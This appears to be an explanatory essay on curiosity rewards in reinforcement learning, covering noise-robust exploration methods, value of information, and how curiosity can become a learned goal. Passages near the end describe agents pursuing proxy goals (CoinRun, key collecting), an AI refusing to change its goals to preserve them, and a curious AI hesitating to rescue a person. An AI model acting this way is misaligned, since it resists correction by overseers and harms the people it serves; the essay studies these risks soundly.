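They tested this in small grid worlds where one action scrambled about half of the agent's next observation. An agent with an ordinary reward for prediction error visited far fewer places once it had this action, while the agent with the deduction was almost unaffected. In Mario and Space Invaders, they added an action that replaced the game screen with a photograph. This trapped both the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and RND. RND should in principle resist noise, but it fails when there are too many different pictures, because there is always another one on which the predictor has not trained. Without the photographs, both methods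 did better than the deduction applied to raw pixels.

The estimate of noise is least reliable in unfamiliar places, where a curious agent most needs it. When a network keeps making errors in a new room, it is hard to tell whether the room is random or merely new, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a clean separation. In Bank Heist, subtracting the estimated noise from the Intrinsic Curiosity Module's reward led the agent to visit more of the maze. It still scored poorly, because it had stopped exploiting the random banks and seeing more of the maze didn't earn points.

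*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) derives a similar subtraction from learning progress. Its ideal reward is the total fall in the world model's error across everything the agent has seen, but recalculating this at every step would be far too slow. If later improvements count as much as immediate ones, the improvements on any one observation add up to the error when the agent first made that observation minus the error left at the end of training, because the errors in between cancel out. The agent can therefore receive its current error minus an estimate of the error that will remain.

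A separate network, the critic, learns this estimate from the errors that the world model still makes just after each update. Its task is easier than the world model's because it only has to learn how hard something is to predict. If it underestimates the noise in a television, the reward stays high and the agent keeps returning to it, which gives the critic more examples until its estimate is right. The estimate also includes any error that the world model is too small to remove. Bhaskara and Wang consider this an efficient use of limited capacity, but it means the agent will stop being rewarded for exploring things that a larger model could learn to predict.

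### Removing what only hindsight could predict

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) avoids estimating the noise. In its example, someone bets on a six in a hidden roll of a die and loses. The bettor could not have predicted the loss, but can infer afterwards that the die showed a number from one to five, and given that number the loss is unsurprising. Someone who didn't know the rules couldn't infer this and would still have something to learn from another bet.

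In their method, one network takes what happened and produces a summary, z, of whatever chance contributed. Another network then reconstructs the outcome from the situation, the action and z. The agent's reward grows with the error in this reconstruction. With this error term alone, the first network could copy the whole outcome into z, which would make every reconstruction perfect and leave the agent with no curiosity reward. The reward and the networks' training therefore include a second term for how closely z is related to the situation and the action. Minimising this term keeps anything the agent could have learned to predict out of z.

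In a small maze where doing nothing filled the screen with random pixels, the original agent kept choosing to do nothing. The version with hindsight explored as well as it did without the noise. A second test used Montezuma's Revenge with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the player's last move instead of making the new one. With curiosity as the only reward, the original agent made no progress, while the version with hindsight explored most of the rooms. It also did as well as the original in the ordinary game.

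The proof that the reward eventually disappears assumes that the networks can represent the world perfectly, and in practice the second term is an approximation made by another network. Most of the comparisons also used only three runs, and the one covering the ten hardest Atari games used only one run of each.

### Disagreement between models

A reward for disagreement among several world models, as in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019), needs no correction for noise once the models have enough data, but the models together require many parameters. *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that the ensemble needed 26.47 million parameters, ten times as many as the single model used by two other methods. Jarrett and colleagues add that large ensembles are difficult to train and that their members often settle on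 the same answer too early. The curiosity reward then disappears before the agent has learned about its environment.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Bhaskara and Wang compared several rewards on a 30-by-30 grid. Each square in the left half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each square in the right half shows a new random pattern on every visit. The agent starts on the random side of the border and makes 35,000 moves. The table gives the world model's average final error on the learnable left half over five runs.

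| What the agent receives reward for | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND, looking at the patterns | 6.84 |
| Seldom-visited squares | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| RND, looking at the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Error minus the critic's estimate of the noise | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true noise | 1.74 |

Predicting grey for every pixel would give an error of 7.07, so the agent rewarded for prediction error learned essentially nothing about the learnable half of the grid. Rewarding one-step learning progress fixed most of this problem but still did worse than moving at random. The agent with the critic spent 71 per cent of its last 5,000 moves in the learnable half, compared with 43 per cent for random moves.

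Random movement works unusually well in this grid because there are no walls. The test also left out ensembles, and Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tried their method in anything larger.

Hou and colleagues did include an ensemble. In their version of MountainCar, a simulated car explores a valley, and one extra action freezes the car and returns a random observation. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each agent visited. Adding the noise cut the share of cells visited from 91 to 13 per cent for the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, from 33 to 13 for Mavor-Parker and colleagues' deduction, from 91 to 61 for the ensemble, and from 77 to 67 for their own measure of learning progress.

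Learning progress lost the least coverage when noise was added, but without noise it covered less than the ensemble. Its six-point lead in the noisy version is inconclusive because there were only five runs, with a standard deviation of almost 15 points. The evidence from a 3D maze is somewhat stronger. Over ten runs, learning progress reached the most places in both noisy versions, with 1,434 of 2,176 when one wall showed static and 1,340 when the agent could trigger the noise itself.

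### The blank wall

A designer might instead penalise surprise. The best possible reward is then zero, and an agent can earn it by watching something that never changes. Lidayan and colleagues describe the result as an agent that sits in front of a blank wall forever. It has no reason to look inside an unfamiliar room, because the surprise would lower its reward.

Penalising surprise can work in dangerous surroundings, where unpredictable events are often harmful, but not in safe ones, where surprise is a poor sign of danger. The problem arises only when the penalty is part of the agent's reward, because the agent then has a reason to avoid new places. Nearly all world models are trained to reduce their own errors, which improves their predictions without giving the agent that reason.

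Learning progress pays nothing for either the wall or the television, because neither has anything left to teach.

### Patterns without end

All the repairs for noise assume that whatever an agent can learn is worth learning. That assumption fails for Byrnes's agent, which he suggests might run an internal computation called Rule 110 for the rest of time, looking for ever deeper patterns in it.

Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that changes step by step according to a fixed rule. A white cell turns black if the cell to its right is black, and a black cell turns white if both of its neighbours are black. All other cells stay as they are. This rule creates moving shapes that collide, merge and produce other shapes. Mathematicians have proved that, given a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can. So there is no general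 shortcut for working out what a row will eventually do, and an agent will never have found every pattern.

An agent that only had to predict the next row of Rule 110 would soon have nothing left to learn, because the rule covers just eight cases. The problem arises when the agent is rewarded for finding larger regularities. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes Schmidhuber's broader theory, in which the reward is proportional to how fast the agent's record of its history gets shorter. Each new regularity the agent finds in Rule 110 lets it shorten that record and earns it a reward.

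Correcting for noise doesn't help with Rule 110, because it is deterministic. Methods that subtract noise have nothing to subtract, methods that use hindsight to explain unpredictable outcomes have none to explain, and an ensemble's members would disagree again with each new kind of pattern. The agent is learning, but what it learns is useless to anyone else. Whether a pattern is useful depends on the task, and none of these curiosity rewards refers to the task.

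It is less clear that the agent would do this forever. An agent rewarded for learning progress prefers whatever it is learning fastest, so if discoveries about Rule 110 became harder to make, studying chemistry or people might earn it more reward. But the agent can always run a simulation internally, without having to travel. The outcome would depend on how quickly the discoveries slowed down, and nobody has run the experiment with an agent capable of making them.

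### What people prefer to learn

People seem to avoid both the unpredictable television and the predictable wall. In 2012 Celeste Kidd and colleagues reported that seven- and eight-month-old infants tended to look away from very predictable or very surprising events and kept watching those in between. Hou and colleagues took the idea for their method from a 2021 study by Ten and colleagues, which found that people track their own learning progress as they explore.

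How the brain might do this is uncertain. Mavor-Parker and colleagues propose that acetylcholine, a chemical messenger, signals how much of an expected error is due to randomness. They designed a virtual-reality experiment on rodents to test this but had not run it. Byrnes notes that people look for novelty and don't want to spend all day in a dark room, yet sometimes dislike being confused. He is unsure whether people have a general drive to reduce prediction error that other motives often outweigh, or no such drive.

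A preference for learnable material doesn't protect people from useless patterns, and a puzzle can take up someone's whole weekend. But hunger, tiredness and loneliness eventually interrupt a person. An agent studying Rule 110 would stop only if its designers had given it some other reward that could compete with curiosity.

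## Curiosity as an end and information-seeking as a means

A lost driver will look at a map even if maps don't interest her. Getting home is her *terminal goal*, which she wants for its own sake, and reading the map is an *instrumental goal*, which she wants only because it helps her get home. Curiosity rewards are given to an agent for gaining information, whether or not the information helps with its task. But an agent whose only terminal goal is its task also has reasons to look for information, and decision theory has a rule for when it should.

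### What a piece of information is worth

The *value of information* is the increase in expected task reward that comes from knowing something before acting. Lidayan and colleagues trace the idea to a 1966 paper by the decision theorist Ronald Howard. If x is what the agent might find out and a is what it might do, the value is

Σ P(x) · maxₐ E[reward | a, x] − maxₐ E[reward | a]

The first term is what the agent can expect if it learns x and then chooses the best action, and the second is what it can expect if it chooses now. The difference is never negative, since the agent can ignore what it learns. It is zero if nothing the agent might find would change its choice.

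The three boxes show how much this can differ from curiosity. Suppose the agent will have to guess the next light from each box, for 1 point per correct guess, and may first open one box once more. A curious agent would open box B, which has shown blue four times out of four, because it offers by far the most information gain. But the agent will guess blue for box B even if the extra light is red, so opening it earns no extra points. An agent that only wanted points would open box C, which has shown each colour 50 times. The extra light there makes one colour slightly more likely, raising the chance of a correct guess from 0.5 to 52/103, an expected gain of about 0.005 points.

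(The formula assumes that the agent cares only about the average number of points. For decision makers who dislike risk, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes two other measures, the rise in expected utility and the most that the decision maker should pay for the information.)

### The caterpillar and the bush

Lidayan and colleagues use the example of a caterpillar that has just hatched on a weed to illustrate exploration without a curiosity reward. Each step it spends eating the weed gives it a reward of 21. Moving between the weed and a nearby bush takes one step and gives a reward of −5. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food in the area, so nine times out of ten the bush has nothing to eat. One time in ten, eating from the bush gives a reward of 150 per step. The caterpillar knows these odds, but it can only find out whether the bush has food by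 going there and trying to eat.

A *discount factor*, γ, determines how much the agent values future rewards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. With γ = 0.95, eating the weed forever is worth 21/(1 − 0.95), or 420.

The alternative is to try the bush, stay if there is food, and otherwise come back for good. If the bush is empty, the caterpillar misses three meals at the weed and pays for two journeys, which comes to 26 + 0.95 × 21 + 0.95² × 26, or about 69. If the bush has food, the caterpillar loses 26 on the way and then gains an extra 129 at every step, which is worth 2,425 overall. The average gain from trying is

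0.1 × 2,425 − 0.9 × 69 ≈ 180

so exploring is worth 600 and staying is worth 420. A less patient caterpillar would get a different answer:

| Discount factor | Stay at the weed | Try the bush |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 105 | 100.5 |
| 0.90 | 210 | 264 |
| 0.95 | 420 | 600 |

The two plans are equally valuable at a discount factor γ of about 0.815. With γ = 0.95, the trip is worthwhile as long as the chance of food is above about 2.8 per cent.

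The caterpillar gets no reward for seeing the bush. It goes because its plan accounts for what it might find there and how it would act on each finding. This kind of planning can be formalized as a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*, in which the agent's state includes everything it has observed so far as well as its physical situation. Going to the bush leads to one of two states of knowledge, and the agent can compare plans that pass through them as it would any other plans. The best plan in this process is also the best way to explore, given the agent's initial beliefs.

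Lidayan and colleagues divide the value of such a state into two parts:

V\*(s, h) = [V\*(s, h) − V\*(s, h₀)] + V\*(s, h₀)

Here s is the physical situation, h is what the agent has observed, h₀ is what it knew at the start, and V\* is the reward it can expect if it acts as well as possible. The last term is the *value of opportunity*, which is how good it is to be in this situation without having learned anything. The part in brackets is the paper's version of the value of information. A caterpillar that has just found food in the bush can expect a reward of 3,000. With only its initial beliefs, a caterpillar at the bush could expect 637, so the value of information is the difference, 2,363.

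Under this definition the value of information can be negative. A caterpillar that has come back from an empty bush expects 420, down from 600 before it left, so what it learned is worth −180. This definition scores a particular finding after the agent has looked, and that finding may be bad news, whereas Howard's measure is calculated before the agent looks and averages over everything it might find.

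### Why ordinary agents need a push

Most reinforcement learning algorithms do not plan like this. According to Lidayan and colleagues, many avoid the enormous calculation by acting as if their beliefs will never change. A caterpillar that plans this way compares only fixed plans. Eating the weed forever is worth 420, and going to the bush and staying there whatever happens is worth 280, so it stays at the weed and never learns about the bush. Even if it started at the bush, it would value trying to eat there at 369 instead of 637, because it would assume it was going back to the weed whatever it found.

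A curiosity reward can make up for this mistake. In the example, a single bonus of more than 140 for reaching the bush would be enough. But a novelty bonus would be just as large if the bush were certain to be empty. Information gain is a better guide only where most of what the agent can learn helps with the task. Lidayan and colleagues warn that it can distract an agent whose surroundings are full of irrelevant things to learn.

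A curiosity reward may therefore substitute for a calculation that the agent doesn't make. If so, an agent that made the calculation wouldn't need the reward.

### The argument that capable minds need not be curious

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two AI safety researchers who oppose the race to build superintelligence, make a general argument along these lines. It appears in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They are replying to people who hope that any sufficiently intelligent AI would value novelty and discovery as humans do. The argument goes:

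1. To be good at getting what it wants, a mind has to investigate things it doesn't understand.
2. A mind can decide what to investigate by estimating how useful the information would be. It doesn't have to enjoy finding out.
3. So a mind can be highly capable without loving discovery.

An agent can seek information as a means to its other goals without valuing discovery for its own sake. People who think curiosity is inevitable usually have good reasons to believe that an agent needs to investigate things, but they wrongly assume that a mind that doesn't delight in discovery would never investigate anything.

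One objection is that some information turns out to be useful in ways nobody could have estimated. Someone who digs up an odd-looking patch of ground out of curiosity might find buried treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people are more curious about some things than others. They are very curious about a strange squawk from the bathroom, slightly curious about a discoloured patch of ground, and not at all curious about why their hand is still attached to their wrist. Evolution shaped these reactions according to what tended to be worth investigating. A mind without such feelings could look at the same history, notice that certain oddities often turn out to be worth investigating for unforeseeable reasons, and adopt a policy of checking them when that takes little effort.

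It might even do this better than people. Human curiosity is much older than science and hasn't adapted to it. The mathematical explanation of lightning often bores students, although it is far more useful than stories about Thor.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that a mind without a love of discovery would have no reason to give itself one. People open car doors to get somewhere, and a drug that made opening them delightful wouldn't make people better at buying groceries. It might make them worse at it, if they became addicted to opening and closing the door without getting in. Similarly, a chess player who is emotionally attached to pawns will probably play worse than one who protects them only when that helps win the game.

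The argument seems right as a claim about what is possible, and the caterpillar is a small example of it. Yudkowsky and Soares also make the stronger claim that a superintelligence would most likely decide what to investigate by calculation. They think even an AI that began with a curiosity drive might replace it with something more efficient, because an agent with limited resources gets more of what it wants if it doesn't waste them on useless puzzles.

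Another of their examples makes this harder to accept. An AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes, they say, would refuse to start wanting happiness because it can foresee that there would then be fewer cubes. An AI that wanted discoveries for their own sake could refuse to stop wanting them for the same reason, since it would foresee making fewer discoveries. Efficiency gives an agent a reason to drop curiosity only if it values curiosity as a means. They partly allow for this, since they expect the pressure towards efficiency to apply to AIs that don't otherwise prefer an emotional way of investigating. They also accept that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about information.

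### Agents that share what they learn

Even the useful part of curiosity may matter less to machines than to animals. In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, the writer known as Gwern argues that curiosity is useful only under certain conditions. The world must contain things an animal could not have evolved to know, but must not be so unpredictable that learning is useless. The animal must also be able to act on what it learns, remember it, and live long enough for the learning to be worth the effort. Plants, which cannot act on discoveries, are never curious, and the young are more curious than the old because they have longer to benefit.

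Many of these conditions come from the limits of animal bodies. A kitten has to practise pouncing because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into it. A robot cat could start with the trained network of an earlier one and spend a few seconds adjusting to its new body. Robots could also pool their raw experience, train in simulation, or learn from recordings of humans, who have already done a lot of exploring.

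A population could also explore without any curious members. In *posterior sampling*, each agent picks one hypothesis about the world at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts as if it were certainly true. If a bush had a 10% chance of having food, about a hundred of a thousand nearby caterpillars would be convinced that it did and would go there to eat. The other nine hundred would stay at the weed, and all of them would soon know whether the bush had food. Gwern compares such agents to fanatics because each one follows its hypothesis until it succeeds or is destroyed, and the result is used to update the shared model.

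Sharing what is learned makes exploration more valuable to the group, even though fewer members have to explore. At a discount factor of 0.8, a lone caterpillar loses 4.5 points on average by going to the bush. A companion that learned the result as soon as the first caterpillar had tried to eat would gain about 31 points on average. A designer could therefore get more exploration from a fleet without making any of its members value exploration for its own sake.

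These alternatives are weakest when the existing data run out. Copying a trained network to new robots saves them from repeating the exploration used to train it, but some agent has to do that exploration first. Recordings of people show only what people have already tried, so they are less help to an AGI that has to invent things. Posterior sampling provides new experience, but losing agents to learn is acceptable only if the agents are expendable and their mistakes harm nobody else.

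### Is the calculation possible?

An agent that plans through everything it might learn soon has too many possibilities to consider. An agent with two possible actions and two possible observations at each step has 4 possible histories after one step and about a trillion after 20. A general agent would face far more.

Even simple problems can be too hard to solve exactly. In *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) study a seller who sets a price for each customer in turn, knowing that one of two demand curves is correct but not which one. Economists had worked on pricing under unknown demand for at least 35 years, but no one had solved this version exactly.

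One of the paper's examples shows why a seller might need to experiment. The chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. A short-sighted seller charges the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer. If this seller thinks the second curve is twice as likely as the first, that price is exactly 1. But at a price of 1 both curves give a 50 per cent chance of a sale, so the seller never learns which is right, however many customers come. The best price is 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under the second, so the seller keeps losing 6 to 8 per cent of the possible revenue.

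Harrison and colleagues found that two modified versions of the short-sighted rule work well, mainly because they avoid prices that reveal too little about demand. Their total shortfall compared with a seller who knows the true demand curve stays below a fixed limit, however many customers arrive. In simulations they did so well that looking for the exact optimum seemed pointless in practice.

A good enough rule of thumb may therefore let an agent do without both the full calculation and a curiosity reward. A rule such as "look into things that seem odd" may produce much the same behaviour as curiosity, but an agent that follows it as a means can drop it where it stops being useful. It is much less clear whether this would work for a general agent, because the seller knows exactly what is uncertain and what each answer would be worth, while an agent in the real world has to discover both.

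### What a beginner cannot calculate

A more serious problem is that a beginner doesn't know the right odds and rewards, which the caterpillar used to work out whether to visit the bush. The robot in the 20-move corridor shows how much such knowledge matters. Suppose it knows that there is a point at the far end and that exactly one of the two moves at each position is correct. Each wrong move then reveals the right one, so the robot fails at about half of the positions and reaches the end on about its 11th attempt, compared with about the 21st for the robot with the curiosity reward.

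Suppose instead that the robot knows nothing about the point and expects every move to earn zero. It then expects no discovery to be useful, so the value of information is zero everywhere, and even perfect calculation gives it no reason to prefer one move to another.

Byrnes's argument about beginners therefore holds even for an agent that can calculate the value of information. An agent that gets useful beliefs from human writing or from its programmers avoids the problem, but one that starts with none needs another way to begin, such as random actions or a curiosity reward. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly discuss minds that are already capable, so their argument doesn't settle how to train such a mind.

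### Byrnes's middle position

Byrnes agrees with much of the argument about mature minds but expects programmers to include curiosity when they train early ones. An AGI could then have a curiosity drive even though highly capable minds don't require one. This could happen even if the need for curiosity is less general than he thinks, since developers can use a curiosity bonus without proof that it is essential.

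Byrnes illustrates from his own life how a mature AGI could manage without a curiosity drive. He has sometimes read a mind-numbingly boring book because it would help him do something he really wanted to do. Curiosity didn't motivate him, since almost anything else would have been more interesting. He would like a beneficial AI to brainstorm, explore and look things up for a similar reason, because it wants to help people and knows that these activities are useful.

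He uses the example of a burning house to explain what could otherwise go wrong. An AI that wants to save him will consider every possible way of getting him out. One that is also curious about how people behave when they are on fire may feel torn about whether to save him. Both AIs gather information, but the second also wants it for its own sake, and that competes with its wish to help.

One objection to Byrnes's view is that circumstances change, so an AI without curiosity might fail to notice a fire hose or a hot floor. He compares this to claiming that a chess program needs a built-in desire to keep its queen, or it might fail to protect her in an unfamiliar position. DeepMind's AlphaZero had no such desire and learned from the results of its games when to protect the queen. Byrnes argues that if an AI's failure to look around was obvious to an observer, a sufficiently intelligent AI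 would notice and correct it too.

The comparison is strong for mature agents and weaker for beginners. A chess game always ends in a result, so a program that loses its queen carelessly soon gets evidence of the mistake. The benefit of learning something may come years later or never, and an agent that did not investigate will often have no way of knowing what it missed. AlphaZero also explored by design, because its search gave extra weight to moves it had seldom tried. That weighting was part of how it chose moves, not part of its reward, which depended only on the outcome of the game. The example therefore shows that designers can build in exploration without rewarding the agent for it, but not that an agent can manage without built-in exploration.

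### Stopping before the truth is known

An agent that values information only as a means will sometimes stop seeking it while still mistaken, and stopping can be the best choice. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974), the economist Michael Rothschild compared a seller who doesn't know the demand for a product to a gambler choosing between two slot machines. As Harrison and colleagues describe the result, a seller who discounts the future and chooses from a limited set of prices may never learn the true demand, even when following the best possible policy.

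Suppose a shop has a product that every customer will buy for $5. The owner is considering a price of $10 and thinks it equally likely that 80 per cent or 20 per cent of customers would pay it. The higher price would therefore bring in an average of either $8 or $2 per customer. The owner uses a discount factor of 0.9 per customer.

It makes sense to try $10. After one refusal, the chance that $10 is the better price falls to 1 in 5, and its expected revenue falls to $3.20. Trying $10 again is still worthwhile, because the owner can go back to $5 at any time and would gain a lot if $10 turned out to be better. But once refusals outnumber sales by two, the chance falls to 1 in 17. The possible gain no longer justifies the expected loss, so the best policy is to return to $5 for good.

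If $10 is the better price, an owner who follows this policy still has a 1 in 16 chance of getting enough early refusals to give it up. On average, one in 17 owners who go back to $5 has abandoned the better price. None of the owners who go back will find out whether they made this mistake, because sales at $5 don't show how many people would pay $10.

Customers who know the seller is learning can make this worse by refusing a price to get a lower one later. In the model in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, the seller often does best to charge prices that reveal nothing useful.

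Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the same pattern on a much larger scale. A superintelligence that wanted only tasty cheesecake might use up a galaxy trying every plausible recipe. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found. It would know that a human would find this boring, but it wouldn't care.

A shop owner who was also curious might keep charging $10 after the two extra refusals. This owner would be more likely to learn the truth, but would at first expect to lose about $2.65 per customer. For the other owners, going back to $5 is the best decision only if they were right about the possibilities to begin with and demand doesn't change. If more people later became willing to pay $10, these owners couldn't tell from their sales at $5.

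## How a curiosity reward becomes a goal of the agent

A reward comes after an action, but a goal has to influence the agent before it acts. The 0.01 points that the corridor robot received for reaching a new position made it head for the next one only because they changed its value function. The same process can turn a curiosity reward into a lasting desire for discovery, although the agent may end up wanting something different from what was rewarded.

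### From reward to wanting

The usual way to train a value function is *temporal-difference learning*. After each step, the agent works out how wrong its last estimate seems to have been:

δ = r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is its estimate for the situation it has just left, r is the reward it has just received, V(s′) is its estimate for the new situation, and γ is the discount factor. The gap δ is the *reward prediction error*. It concerns how much reward the agent expected, whereas the prediction errors behind many curiosity rewards concern what it expected to observe. The agent then corrects the old estimate by a fraction of the gap:

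V(s) ← V(s) + α·δ

The fraction α is the *learning rate*. The corridor robot used a rule of this kind with a learning rate of one half.

Suppose a bell always rings just before a drink with a reward of 1. The first drink is unexpected, so the estimate for the bell goes up. Once that estimate reaches 1 (ignoring the discount), the drink no longer produces an error, but the bell does because nothing predicts it.

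Dopamine neurons in the midbrain behave much like this. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes them firing rapidly in response to unexpected rewards. According to *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards*, their response to a reward shrinks steadily as the reward becomes more predictable, although in one earlier study 12 per cent of the neurons still responded to fully predictable rewards.

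An agent with a world model can also apply its value estimates to situations it has only imagined. Before any drink has arrived, it chooses a plan that leads to the bell because the bell has a high value. For such an agent, wanting something amounts to giving a high value to plans that include it.

Byrnes, in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), distinguishes learning new desires from learning about the world. Hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala improves someone's world model without changing their desires, whereas trying a new activity and enjoying it gives them a new desire. A curiosity reward blurs this distinction by rewarding the agent for learning about the world. After hearing about Kampala, a curious agent may want more facts about capitals.

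### Ten unfamiliar doors

Suppose an agent is in a long hallway of closed doors. It receives 1 point for its first look into each room and nothing for looking again. If it kept a separate estimate for every door, as the corridor robot did for every move, it would learn nothing about the doors it hadn't tried. A capable agent would instead estimate values from features that many situations share. Let one of these features be "unfamiliar", which is 1 for a door the agent has never opened and 0 for any other door. The agent's estimate for a door is this number times a weight, w, which starts at zero. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no later rewards to consider, each new door changes the weight by

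w ← w + 0.1 × (1 − w)

After n different doors, the weight is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.10 after one door, 0.41 after five, 0.65 after ten and 0.99 after fifty.

The agent stops valuing a room once it has looked inside. The feature is 0 for a familiar room, so the estimate is 0. The reward is also 0, so there is no error and the weight doesn't change. Even if the agent went back to the first ten rooms a thousand times and found nothing, it would still value the eleventh door at 0.65.

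A curiosity reward, unlike other rewards, leads an agent to want whatever fits the description "something unfamiliar", rather than any particular thing. An agent rewarded for sugar learns to want sweet things, which stay sweet. But each thing that brings a curiosity reward soon becomes familiar and stops producing it, so only the description continues to predict reward.

It can also compete with the agent's work. Suppose delivering a parcel has a value of 0.5, and the agent has time either to deliver the parcel or to open one more door. Up to the sixth door, it would rather deliver the parcel. After the seventh, it would rather open the next door, because the weight has risen to 0.52.

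The example assumes that the agent can tell in advance that a door is unfamiliar. A game-playing program that sees only the current screen and has no memory can't do this, so it may learn that particular places are rewarding without developing a general preference for new ones. A brain-like AGI would remember where it had been, so it could recognize that a door was unfamiliar.

### What the agent might come to want

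Byrnes points out that an agent can want only things it has a concept of. The reward function may contain an exact formula for surprise or information gain, but the agent's learned desire has to attach to a concept in its world model, and several concepts may predict the reward equally well.

Suppose the first ten rooms are all libraries, with signs on their doors. "Unfamiliar" and "library" are then both present every time, so they share the credit. Each weight rises by a tenth of the remaining error in each room, and after ten rooms each is about 0.45. The agent now values an unfamiliar workshop at 0.45, the same as a library it has already seen, which will give no reward.

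The agent would correct this if it kept visiting both old and new libraries, because the weight on "library" would approach zero and the weight on "unfamiliar" would approach 1. But if it moved to a district with no libraries, it would never make the visits that lower the weight on "library", so it would keep valuing libraries.

The order of the agent's experience also matters. If it had opened ten doors of other kinds before the ten libraries, "unfamiliar" would already have predicted most of the reward. That would have left less error to share, and the weight on "library" would have reached only 0.16.

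An agent might therefore come to value new places, the state of being surprised, puzzles, knowledge or a particular subject. While it is opening doors these all lead to the same behaviour. They come apart if the agent later gets two things it never had in training, a device that erases its memory and a book that explains everything in the building:

| What the agent values | Does it erase its memory? | Does it read the book? |
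|---|---|---|
| Places it has never been | No, it leaves for another building | Only to find out where to go next |
| Being surprised | Yes, so that everything is surprising again | Yes, and again after each erasure |
| Solving puzzles | Perhaps, to solve them again | No, it would spoil them |
| Knowing things | No, it protects its memory | Yes |
| Libraries | No | Only the chapter on libraries |

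These are clean cases, and a trained agent would probably have some mixture of them.

Even "knowing things" is ambiguous, because an agent could seek knowledge or merely belief. In *Natural curiosity*, the philosopher Jennifer Nagel (2023) discusses the view of Peter Carruthers, another philosopher, who at times describes curiosity as aiming at belief. A false belief settles a question as firmly as a true one, so an agent that only wanted its questions settled might be content with wrong answers. Nagel's own theory is that curiosity aims at knowledge, although the signal that rewards curious animals is surprise. Creatures that learn by correcting their errors gain knowledge when events surprise them. That seems plausible for animals, which can't edit their memories, but an agent that can edit its memories could be surprised without gaining any lasting knowledge.

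Experiments with game-playing programs have shown that agents learn goals that merely accompanied the reward. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game in which the rewarded coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. In another of their games, agents earned reward for opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce in training, and when the researchers made them plentiful, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for.

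Information resembles the keys in these experiments, since it also gives an agent access to other things. The results with keys suggest that an agent could come to want information for its own sake, even without a curiosity reward, if information had reliably come before success. The experiments don't test this directly, because the games were simple and the agents had no curiosity reward.

### Monkeys, pens and trivia

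Animals offer better evidence that information can itself act as a reward. In 2009, Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka reported that monkeys preferred to find out in advance how much water they would get, even though knowing did not change the amount. The review *To know or not to know?* cites this work among the evidence that midbrain dopamine neurons represent the value an animal puts on information, as well as the value of food and water.

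Nagel describes a 2019 experiment in which rhesus monkeys gave up some of their juice to learn the outcome of a gamble early. They gave up juice in proportion to the information they gained, and gave up the most when the odds were close to even. This is what one would expect if their brains used something like an information-gain reward.

A monkey might instead want the information only because it enjoys looking forward to a large drink that it knows is coming. *The value of what's to come* reports brain scans of people that fit this explanation. One region at the front of the brain tracked the value of anticipation while people waited. The dopamine regions of the midbrain responded to advance information according to how much it changed the anticipation and reward the person could expect.

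Anticipation can't easily explain why people want information they don't expect to benefit from. In a 2016 study that Nagel describes, participants waited four minutes in a room with trick pens. They knew that pens with a red sticker always gave a mildly painful shock when clicked, that green ones never did, and that yellow ones might or might not. On average they clicked 4.16 yellow pens, 1.69 green ones and 1.03 red ones. In another experiment, people accepted the risk of a shock to learn the answer to a trivia question or the secret of a magic trick. They took greater risks when they were more curious, and these decisions involved the same reward areas of the brain as gambles for snacks.

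Nagel notes that it is hard to explain how people behave with the pens without also predicting that they will be constantly tempted to flip coins. She suggests that a yellow pen offers something easy to learn, while the next coin flip is just as uncertain but offers nothing to learn.

Rhesus monkeys also worked eagerly at a mechanical puzzle with six catches, clasps and levers until they could open it reliably, although they could see from the start that it contained no food.

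These findings fit the idea that curiosity rewards produce desires in brains the way other rewards do. But in most of these experiments the reward was still available, so the results can't distinguish an animal's learned love of knowledge from its built-in reward for gaining it. *Seeking motivation and reward* defines a reward as anything that prompts and reinforces approach, and counts novel stimuli alongside food and water. That definition doesn't distinguish a monkey that works towards information from one that values it.

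The best evidence for a learned goal may be people who organise their lives around knowledge. Scholars read dull books and sit through tedious meetings to protect their time for research, which an innate reward for novelty would give them little reason to do. Their value function must have come to assign knowledge a high enough value to outweigh the boredom, although pride, friendship and salary could also have contributed.

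### Whether reward itself becomes the goal

None of the goals in the table is reward itself. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that this is typical. He defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing it without reward, and he doesn't expect training to produce many of them.

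In his main example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the thoughts that led to the action, which were about rubbish. Later the robot realises what the button does. It could press the button itself, but that would only teach it to press buttons, and more rubbish would stay on the floor, so a robot that cares about rubbish has a reason to leave the button alone.

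In response to the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the only red object is the one that gives reward, training favours agents that reach red objects as much as agents that seek reward. He adds that evolution selected for passing on genes without producing animals that care about doing so. He allows that agents may also care about reward to a lesser degree, as many people care about pleasure.

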